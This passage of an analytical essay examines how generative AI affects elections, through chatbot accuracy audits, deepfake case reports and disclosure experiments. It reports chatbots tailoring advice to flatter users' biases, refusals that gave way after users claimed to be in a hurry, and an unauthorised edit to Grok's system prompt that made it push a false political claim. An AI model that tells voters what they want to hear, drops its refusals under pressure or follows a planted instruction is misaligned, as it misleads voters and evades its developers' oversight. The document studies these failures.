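The highest recent rate comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer can fail that combined test because of its sources even if its facts are correct, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how many answers would mislead a voter.

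States United, a non-profit, found no factual errors when it tested AI answers to voters' questions in early 2026. A few months earlier, it had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI summaries. The method explains part of the drop. The first round covered three questions in six states, and the second covered a longer list of questions in only three states. During the second round, Google also switched from written summaries to lists of links with only nine words of text, which left little room for error. ChatGPT was still writing full answers, so some of the improvement is probably real.

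Accurate answers could still be of limited use. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

The most detailed audit of what chatbots say about voting rules is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The researchers tested six models in June 2026. They consulted election officials and wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Analysts then compared every reply with a full answer prepared from official sources. In English, 71% of replies were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89% accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%, and twice gave the wrong date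 for Election Day.

Only 55% of replies in Spanish were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, so citizens who ask in Spanish get less reliable answers from the same product.

The researchers say only the outdated and wrong replies could seriously mislead a voter. That may be too narrow, since by their own definition an "incomplete" reply could also lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. On the other hand, they chose states with recent or disputed rule changes and asked each question only once. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards the consumer apps have.

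Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, found a similar rate in October. It reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of its safeguards may not have been active in the developer interface used for the study. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the web and found them similar.

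| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election news | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states | 6.9% and 8.2% |
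| States United, early 2026 | Voting, candidates and counting in three states | 0% |

Chatbots can still give inaccurate or incomplete answers when they have access to the web. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 95% of the time when asked about the midterms, and concluded that users were getting up-to-date information. But in the June audit, the same model, with web search switched on, gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the English questions. Supplying chatbots with official data directly may work better. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Most of the audits came before that change.

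At the October rate, if 1,000 people each asked one question about logistics, 59 would get an answer that could mislead them. Many would find out in time from a polling card or a friend, but others would not. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, an error that can keep people from voting.

### Famous falsehoods and obscure races

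Chatbots are better at rejecting false stories that fact-checkers have already examined. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters working with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

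The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though a page of search results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Some of the chatbots' other answers were muddled. For example, Meta AI presented a fake French magazine report as real and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

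Few of these stories are very relevant to congressional elections, but the June audit had a similar result for American elections. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as non-citizen voting and ballot drop boxes, at most 4% of any model's answers endorsed the misleading claim.

The supply of good sources is a likely reason for the contrast with voting rules. Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce. A famous falsehood attracts fact-checks, while a county's ballot rules may appear on one page that changes every two years. Finn, Bell and colleagues found that generative AI also tends to skew its answers towards national politics.

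That is unfortunate, because voters want the most help with obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests.

### Answers that change with the voter

Two people can ask the same chatbot about the same race and get different answers. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a study of models during the 2024 campaign. Some models changed their answers considerably in response to cues in the prompt, while others were stable. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, researchers say it is too early to say whether chatbots are systematically biased.

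David Rand, who worked on the persuasion experiments, told the New York Times that AI tends to reaffirm users' biases. A test in *LLMs as voting advice machines* seems to support this. The test gave models descriptions of voters, such as "typically Republican". The models sometimes recommended a party, and all 700 recommendations matched the voter described.

A chatbot can match its advice to voters' priorities without flattering them. Suppose Nadia and Paul ask about a plan to borrow money for local schools. Nadia cares most about schools, and Paul cares most about low taxes. A chatbot that suggests a yes vote to her and a no vote to him may be giving both of them good advice. It would be flattering them if it told Nadia that the plan would cost her household $40 a year and told Paul, who lives in an identical house, that it would cost him $400. It would also be flattering them, more subtly,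 if it left out whatever each of them would dislike hearing. Either way, both would become more confident without having their opinions tested.

One precaution is for chatbots to give every voter the same facts before any advice. Sarah Cen, who led the study of the 2024 campaign, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there, even if that takes longer.

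Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting aids, using voter profiles based on the parties' positions. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. For one chatbot the share was above 80%. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even for profiles that matched their positions.

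The American models had a much easier task because they had only two parties to choose from, and the description often named the right one. For a Dutch voter who lists opinions on housing, nitrogen and asylum, a chatbot has to compare those opinions with the positions of more than a dozen parties, and the chatbots evidently couldn't do this reliably. A chatbot can therefore give a voter a badly wrong recommendation even if nobody told it to favour any party.

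### Recommendations after a refusal

The large chatbots usually decline to say whom to vote for, but McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that they don't always decline. According to Bot Mutiny, journalists tested this by presenting themselves to five chatbots as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation, and an independent worried about the cost of living.

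All five chatbots refused at first. Saying that the voter was in a hurry overcame most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative but not to the independent. Gemini refused all three. The study team at Innovating for the Public Good calls refusals that give way after further prompting "leaky refusals".

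OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't represent normal use. Anthropic said that Claude was responding to the criteria in the prompts. Anthropic's defence is fairly convincing, since lists appeared only for the voters with clear leanings, and a list of candidates who support abortion rights isn't an endorsement of them. The refusal may do more harm than the list, because someone who has just read that a chatbot doesn't recommend candidates has a reason to take the names that follow for neutral research.

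Tactical advice is harder for a voter to check than a candidate's record, because it depends on a forecast of how everyone else will vote. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. It declined, so she asked for progressive voter guides and strategic options, and said she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the city council. When asked who was winning a race, all the platforms in the October study commonly cited prediction markets, where people bet on the result.

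### Grok and "white genocide"

Taylor had to press Claude for its view, but Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave users a political claim they hadn't asked about. On 14 May 2025, users who tagged it in posts on subjects such as baseball got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organised campaign to exterminate the country's white farmers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, had publicly made similar claims.

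xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

Nobody measured whether the replies changed any opinions, and many readers probably found them strange. The episode is better evidence about control, because within hours one edit changed what a widely used chatbot told the public, and the company's own checks didn't stop it. An instruction to make the same claim only in conversations about South Africa or immigration would have been much harder to spot. Publishing system prompts would help outsiders find an instruction like that, but wouldn't reveal a slant that came from post-training.

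### When a voter hands over the decision

Asking a chatbot for advice can be as autonomous as calling a well-informed friend. But a voter usually can't retrieve a ballot once it is cast, unlike the pilot in Floridi and Cowls's example, who can take back control in mid-flight. Voters therefore need some way of noticing bad advice before they vote.

The voters interviewed by the New York Times differed in how much of the decision they kept:

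- Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, had Claude summarise each candidate, checked some of the links and then chose. He spent an hour instead of about 20. Claude did research for him, but the decision was his.
- Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, asked Claude which ones fitted his values. He got down to two and asked it how to vote strategically. His values guided the choice, though he relied on Claude to know which candidates shared them.
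- Johnson supplied one standard, libertarianism, and let ChatGPT apply it. He said afterwards that he felt lazy and wasn't sure that everything was correct.

None of them handed over the decision entirely. A voter who did would upload the ballot, say nothing about what mattered to them, and copy out the names that came back. They couldn't tell a good list from a bad one or say what the vote was for. Judging by the records, this is rare, but the records don't show what people do with the answers.

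Voters have always copied lists from parties and trade unions, but they generally know what those organizations want and can allow for it. A chatbot's list has no comparable purpose behind it for voters to take into account, and if the chatbot has a fault like the one in the Dutch test, it will affect everyone who asks.

A stronger objection applies to contests for minor offices, where voters who don't ask a chatbot may just guess. The political scientist Yamil Velez, who ran the stealth persuasion experiment, told the New York Times that it is important to consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. Someone who would otherwise pick a judge by the sound of a name loses very little by asking a chatbot. If they first say what they want from a judge and then read the chatbot's reasons, the vote is more their own than a guess would have been. Relying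 on a chatbot is harder to defend in a race for governor, where good information is easy to find.

### Search engines and voter guides

Search engines traditionally left more of the work to voters than chatbots do, because voters had to choose which links to open. That difference is shrinking. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw an AI summary followed fewer links to other websites. Removing the summary isn't clearly better. When Google went back to showing only links during the States United audit, the average number of sources rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but voters had no indication of which one was official. Velez said that a year earlier he would have recommended a search engine over a chatbot, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

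Chatbots' answers depend on what people publish online. Velez expects chatbots to favour candidates who get more local press and social media coverage, and campaign strategists have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Voters may accept sentences in a chatbot's answer that they wouldn't trust in a candidate's leaflet.

The state's election website is the better source for deadlines and polling places, because the office that publishes the rules also runs the election. To help voters choose between parties, the Netherlands has online voting aids that show every voter the same statements and use a fixed rule to compare the answers with the parties' positions. Whoever selects the statements has some influence over the result, but anyone can inspect them, and two voters with the same answers get the same match. Unlike these aids,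 a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term and cover 40 local contests on one ballot, so it would be sensible for the chatbot to explain the statements and the voting aid to do the matching.

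## Case reports of generative AI in elections

Most wrong answers in the chatbot audits were accidents. Since 2023, people have also used generative AI to deceive voters, and journalists, regulators and courts have documented several cases in detail.

The Cambridge Analytica scare is a good reason to read such reports carefully. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the company had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and boasted of using psychological profiles to sway elections. Britain's data regulator closed its inquiry in 2020 after finding that the company's methods were mostly common commercial ones and that its staff had worried about its exaggerated claims.

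### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared on the messaging app Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never happened, and the fake was unpolished. VSquare's *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* describes a still picture of the two with poor sound and subtitles.

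The timing helped the recording spread. Slovak law bans campaigning for 48 hours before a vote, and The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* reports that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the recording. The police warned people about AI fakes in general, while a former judge and a former member of parliament shared the recording. According to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, it reached more than 100,000 people even though the news agency AFP quickly identified it as fake.

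Progressive Slovakia was ahead in the exit polls but lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18% to 23%. Newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung.

The gap between the exit polls and the count is poor evidence that the recording turned voters towards Smer. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had persuaded would already have appeared in them as a Smer voter. The gap must have another cause, and *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) suggests that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and often refused to answer.

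The numbers are also against it. Slovaks cast about 3 million valid votes:

Smer's lead = (23% − 18%) × 3,000,000 ≈ 150,000 votes

A voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so about 75,000 switches would account for the lead. That is three-quarters of the 100,000 people the recording is known to have reached. The real audience was probably larger, because nobody can count what people forward in private chats. But even with 500,000 listeners, 15% would have had to change sides, and many were never going to vote for Šimečka. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Šimečka's party, also doubted the recording's effect. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, he cites the party's analysis, which suggested that the party did better than its rival among people who decided in the last days.

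De Nadal and Jančárik point to older causes, including long-standing sympathy for Russia and very low trust in institutions. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. These people already believed in the kind of fraud they heard about in the recording, so it may have hardened opinions more often than it changed them. It was still an attack on authenticity, because anyone who turned against Šimečka over it was acting on a forgery, and the silence law made it harder for them to find out in time.

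### New Hampshire, January 2024

Two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, Democrats received phone calls in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 people were called. The advice made no sense, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

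Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to ordering the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, whose campaign denied knowing about it. A magician from New Orleans said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, which took less than 20 minutes. Kramer maintained that he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined him $6 million, and the company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Nobody disputes who arranged the call or what it told people, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of attempted voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party didn't recognise it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden hadn't entered the race.

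Biden won easily through write-in votes, and nobody has established how many people the call kept at home. Of the cases here, this one offers the best opportunity to measure an effect, because American states record who voted, though not for whom. A researcher with the call list could compare the turnout of the people on it with that of similar Democrats who got no call.

The call attacked voters' agency by trying to make them falsely believe they had a reason not to vote, rather than by closing polling stations. Like the false election date in Ruth's cloned-voice call, it would have kept voters from carrying out a decision they had already made.

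Generative AI can also help candidates communicate with voters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* describes a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages when he met voters.

### Romania, 2024

Romania's case is the most serious here because a court cancelled a national vote, but it provides the weakest evidence about generative AI. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with single-digit support in most polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

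Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that suddenly became very active in support of Georgescu in the last two weeks of the campaign, along with payments to influencers who didn't label their posts as advertising. The files also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The intelligence services suspected a foreign state, and many people assumed it was Russia. But the Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of the country's main parties, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

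None of this proves that generative AI was used. Paid people can run accounts, simple software can post comments, and influencers can read from a brief. The court's ruling mentioned "artificial intelligence" and undeclared money, but the published files identified no AI-made video or text that could explain the result. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in the wider sense, and it probably mattered a good deal because it showed Georgescu's videos to people who hadn't looked for them. But recommendation systems have worked this way for years, and they don't generate content.

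The judges annulled the election because of how the campaign had been run, without calculating how many votes had changed. Their reasoning resembles the idea of process harm. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

If thousands of coordinated accounts passed for a spontaneous movement, they gave voters a false picture of what other Romanians thought, which is a problem of authenticity. Annulling the election then took some agency away from voters. It discarded more than 9 million ballots, including invalid ones, and the authorities excluded Georgescu from the new election in May 2025. These measures may have been justified, but they restricted voters severely on the basis of disputed evidence.

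### Ireland, October 2025

In the week of Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook video imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. In it, a familiar newsreader appeared to announce that Catherine Connolly, the left-wing favourite, was withdrawing, and a fake Connolly confirmed this at an apparent campaign event. The bulletin also falsely reported that Friday's vote was cancelled because her rival, Heather Humphreys, had won automatically.

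The false report of Connolly's withdrawal was plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn less than three weeks earlier, and voters had just seen genuine news bulletins about it. Irish press reports put the video's reach at almost 30,000 in about six hours, before Meta removed it. Connolly called it a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters and complained to the electoral authorities.

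She won with 63% of first-preference votes, so the video didn't change the winner. It may still have fooled a few hundred people into staying at home without anyone noticing.

The fake threatened both sides of autonomy. A voter who believed only the first half would think her preferred option was gone and might reluctantly choose Humphreys. If she also believed the second half, she wouldn't vote.

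### Candidate deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

Before the American elections of 3 November 2026, AI-made advertising became an ordinary campaign expense. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count:

| Date of the count | AI-made or AI-enhanced ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
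| 29 October 2026 | 289 | More than $187 million |

Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, compares the last figure with less than $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Republicans and their allies paid for 82% of the ads. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the Republican share as 90%. The two percentages are probably consistent, because the first seems to be a share of ads and the second a share of spending. Wright puts Republican spending at about $169 million, which is 90% of $187 million.

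These totals include all ads found to use AI, not only deepfakes, so an ad with an AI-made background counts the same as one that fabricates an opponent's speech. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified the ads through press reports, AI disclaimers and checks of the visuals. It describes its count as too low, because no federal rule requires a label and 69% of the ads it had found by September carried none.

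James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets of AI-generated ads. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a realistic video of him beaming at the camera and reciting posts he had written years before. Reuters (2026) noted that the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in type that was easy to miss. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, spent a six-figure sum on ads in which a fake Talarico sang in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). In September his opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico delivered remarks on religion and biological sex. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that the remarks were based on real ones, but the ad changed some of the wording and left out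 some of the context.

These ads are harder to judge than the Irish video because many of the words were Talarico's own, and campaigns have always quoted their opponents selectively. A voter who reads an old post can wonder when Talarico wrote it and whether he still agrees with it, but the AI video makes him appear to be saying it to her now, with a smile. The fact-check *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that AI ads skewed both his words and his positions.

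Clearly labeling a video as synthetic might not remove its effect on voters. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who know a video is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it. That would be a problem on Frankfurt's account of autonomy, because few voters would want to be influenced by something they know a candidate never did.

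Other ads were closer to cartoons. One for Michael Lee, a Republican leader in North Carolina's state senate, showed his opponent Jessica Bichler, a yoga teacher, twisted like a pretzel, with a cheerful disclaimer about AI. Viewers were unlikely to mistake the image for a recording, and it probably damaged anyone's autonomy no more than a drawing would.

Talarico won, and Bichler beat Lee. Talarico had run ads mocking the fakes, including one labeled "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). After the election, Wright concluded that the AI ads "clearly didn't resonate", and the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, is just as definite. Republican strategists were more cautious and told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use the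 technology.

The losses don't support such a firm conclusion. Republicans bought most of the AI ads in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere, so almost any ad would have looked like a failure. Talarico might have won by more without them. Comparing Republicans who used AI with those who didn't would be a little better, but candidates who are already behind may be more willing to take risks like this. People judged the Slovak recording effective because its target lost and the Texas ads ineffective because their target won, but each result had many other causes.

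### AI-written campaign texts

Campaigns in the midterms also used AI to text with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and that deciding to use it was perhaps the most complicated decision of his campaign. He used it to help voters feel that someone was listening to them. The systems run on language models given campaign-approved material. They record what each voter cares about, and some try to change the voter's mind.

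Their direct effect on votes was probably tiny. One campaign's reply rates came to 17 to 34 long exchanges for every 10,000 voters it targeted. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot arguing for one candidate changed the stated vote of roughly 2% of Americans and perhaps 5% of Canadians and Poles. If the texts worked as well as that:

low estimate: 17 × 2% ≈ 0.3 votes

high estimate: 34 × 5% ≈ 1.7 votes

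That is at most about two votes per 10,000 people, and probably fewer, because voters who text back for an hour may already support the candidate. The records of the conversations may be more useful to a campaign than the conversations themselves. If 170 people in a district write back and 90 of them complain about hospital closures, the candidate knows to talk about hospital closures next week.

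Of all the uses of AI in these cases, this one has the best claim to respect autonomy, because it gives voters something to answer and a campaign text is openly partisan in a way that a general assistant isn't. Whether it does respect autonomy depends largely on whether the voter knows that software is writing the replies. Researchers have separately tested how voters react when they do know. Parsi wants people to feel heard, but if nobody on the campaign reads the exchange, that feeling is mistaken.

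### From an attempt to a changed result

To prove an attempt, an investigator needs the recording, the payment or a confession, and some idea of who was behind it. Proving an effect on the result takes a comparison:

effect = votes cast − votes there would have been without the fake

Officials count the votes cast after a fake circulates, but nobody observes how people would have voted without it. Experiments use a control group to estimate this, whereas a real election has no group of voters that differs from the rest only in having missed the fake. The Slovak recording, for example, seems to have spread widely on Telegram channels that favoured Fico, so many of the people who heard it would have voted differently from other Slovaks anyway.

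Close races are the worst case, because a fake can change the winner through an effect too small for any survey to detect. Suppose a fake keeps 500 people at home in a contest with 300,000 voters, and their candidate loses by 400 votes. The fake has changed the winner but lowered turnout by less than 0.2 percentage points. A randomised experiment would need about 700,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small, which is more people than voted.

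Case reports are a biased sample too. They cover fakes that somebody noticed, usually because the fake was crude, the target was famous or the timing was outrageous. A false message in one town's group chat may leave no trace, and so may a chatbot error that makes someone lose their vote. On the other hand, reporters have little reason to write about a deepfake that nobody watched. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* treats the evidence from 2024 as glimpses, and concludes only that AI was not widely used to deceive American voters in the general election.

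The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the elections it examined, according to Tech Policy Press. This is evidence against large effects, which would probably have shown up as unusual gaps between late polls and results, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help politicians who don't make them, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

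Falsely calling a real recording fake works because guilty and innocent people give the same denial. Suppose 1 in 50 damaging recordings of politicians is fake, and every politician recorded denies it. Then 98% of the denials are lies, and voters can safely ignore them. If AI raises the share of fakes to 1 in 2, half the denials are true, so a guilty politician's denial becomes much more believable.

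Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that this is a greater danger than people believing fakes. Experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno with more than 15,000 Americans partly support his view. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation regained some support if people had only read about it, but little or none if there was a video. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video was cheap, so video evidence may now be less effective against such denials.

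Voters can't rely on chatbots to identify deepfakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

De Nadal and Jančárik describe the reverse tactic, in which politicians share a deepfake and claim to think it is real. This gives the fake a well-known person's endorsement, and a politician who is caught can call it an honest mistake. Something similar happened in Slovakia.

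Both tactics undermine authenticity, but the liar's dividend does so without a forgery. A voter who dismisses a genuine recording of her candidate taking a bribe as fake can no longer use that evidence. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms, where survey results showed that election officials were concerned that AI content would erode public trust in the election itself. Officials also need the public to believe genuine material they publish, such as a video of an orderly count.

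### Whether the dangers have been overestimated

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated generative AI's effect on election results. It reviews the 2024 elections and finds that the predicted disasters didn't happen, and that familiar causes, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

Simon and Altay divide the fear that AI will flood elections with falsehoods into three steps. AI would have to produce more falsehoods than reliable information, the falsehoods would have to reach people, and those people would have to believe and act on them. Simon and Altay grant the first step for the sake of argument and think the second is the main obstacle, because attention is limited and campaigns already fill it. They have good evidence on the third step. In one trial, about 1.7 million persuadable Americans saw an average of 754 political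 ads each over eight months, and the effect on turnout was barely distinguishable from zero.

In their view, better fakes don't change much because poor ones already satisfy the people who want them. A picture with a false caption is enough for someone looking for proof of fraud. People mostly judge the source, so a shaky phone video from the BBC persuades more people than a flawless one from a stranger. The Slovak recording fits this view, since it sounded bad and spread partly because well-known people shared it.

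The argument is strong against claims that AI decided a particular national election, and the 2026 midterms give no reason to abandon it. It has two weak points. First, De Nadal and Jančárik object that low average exposure to misinformation is not very reassuring in a country like Slovakia, where trust in the news is low and much of the traffic is private. A small group of believers can also have a large influence on politics. Second, Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 countries in which people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They take this as a sign that voters aren't gullible, but the same scepticism helps politicians dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

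Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They expect influence operations to move from single fakes to swarms, in which many AI-run accounts work together, join online communities and pretend to be ordinary members. The aim is mainly to make an opinion look popular, rather than to win an argument. The paper is a forecast based on what models can do and on simpler influence operations, and it doesn't document a swarm that has influenced an election.

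Simon and Altay's objections only partly apply to the forecast, because it doesn't rely on better content. People reasonably treat agreement among others as evidence, such as when 1,000 neighbours have separately concluded that a candidate is corrupt. But if one operator runs all 1,000 accounts, they should carry no more weight than one stranger's opinion. A voter who can't tell the difference will give that opinion far too much weight, even if every post is polite and contains no checkable falsehood. Swarms would still face the bottleneck of getting people to read their posts, since new accounts with no followers reach very few people.

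One operation from 2026 gives a rough check. Ahmed reports that in October OpenAI disclosed an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. They used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write the articles, and legitimate outlets published some of them. It matches some of what Schroeder and colleagues expect, but not the most worrying parts:

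| Expected of a swarm | The Iranian operation |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities | Seven invented reporters, each with a persona |
| Accounts that coordinate with one another | People ran it and used ChatGPT to write |
| Constant adjustment to readers' reactions | None reported |
| Very little human supervision | Operatives placed the stories |
| Activity across many platforms | Outlets in several parts of the world |

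Generative AI sped up an old kind of propaganda. People planted articles under false names long before AI, and a few capable writers could have produced 100 stories by hand. But the operatives also used the trust that readers already had in their local paper. This got around one of Simon and Altay's strongest points, that generative AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy.

The absence of a documented swarm is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI caught this operation because the operatives used its product. A group that ran an open model on its own computers would have no AI company monitoring its use, and the better its accounts imitated ordinary people, the less likely anyone would be to document them.

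## Surveys and trials of disclosure and warnings

Daniel came to support rent control after nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot. He might have kept more control over his decision if someone had told him that he was talking to an AI or that it had instructions to argue for rent control, or had given him a quick way to check its 22 claims.

If he knows only that the speaker is an AI, he still doesn't know what it is trying to do. If he also knows its aim, he can allow for missing arguments, but he can't tell which claims are false. Checking the claims would expose the false ones but wouldn't give him the landlords' side.

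### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

In the experiment where disclosing a chatbot's aim halved its effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a simple AI label. One group saw a prominent label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The chatbot moved this group by 13.1 points and people who saw no label by 12.6. The experiment had 1,500 participants, enough to rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points.

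The label gave people little new information. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with written policy messages, where labels might matter more because readers can't easily tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The messages moved support by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

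In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues likewise found that an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs equally well whether they presented it as an AI or as an expert. Only 45% of the expert group later described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding the suspicious participants didn't change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI, which suggests that this perception can make them less persuasive. If so, it may hinder accurate messages more than false ones. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants identified accurate AI outputs as AI-generated 69.7% of the time, but pseudoscientific content only 48.5% of the time, so someone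 who distrusted everything that sounded like AI would reject a larger share of the accurate content.

### What people think of campaigns that use AI

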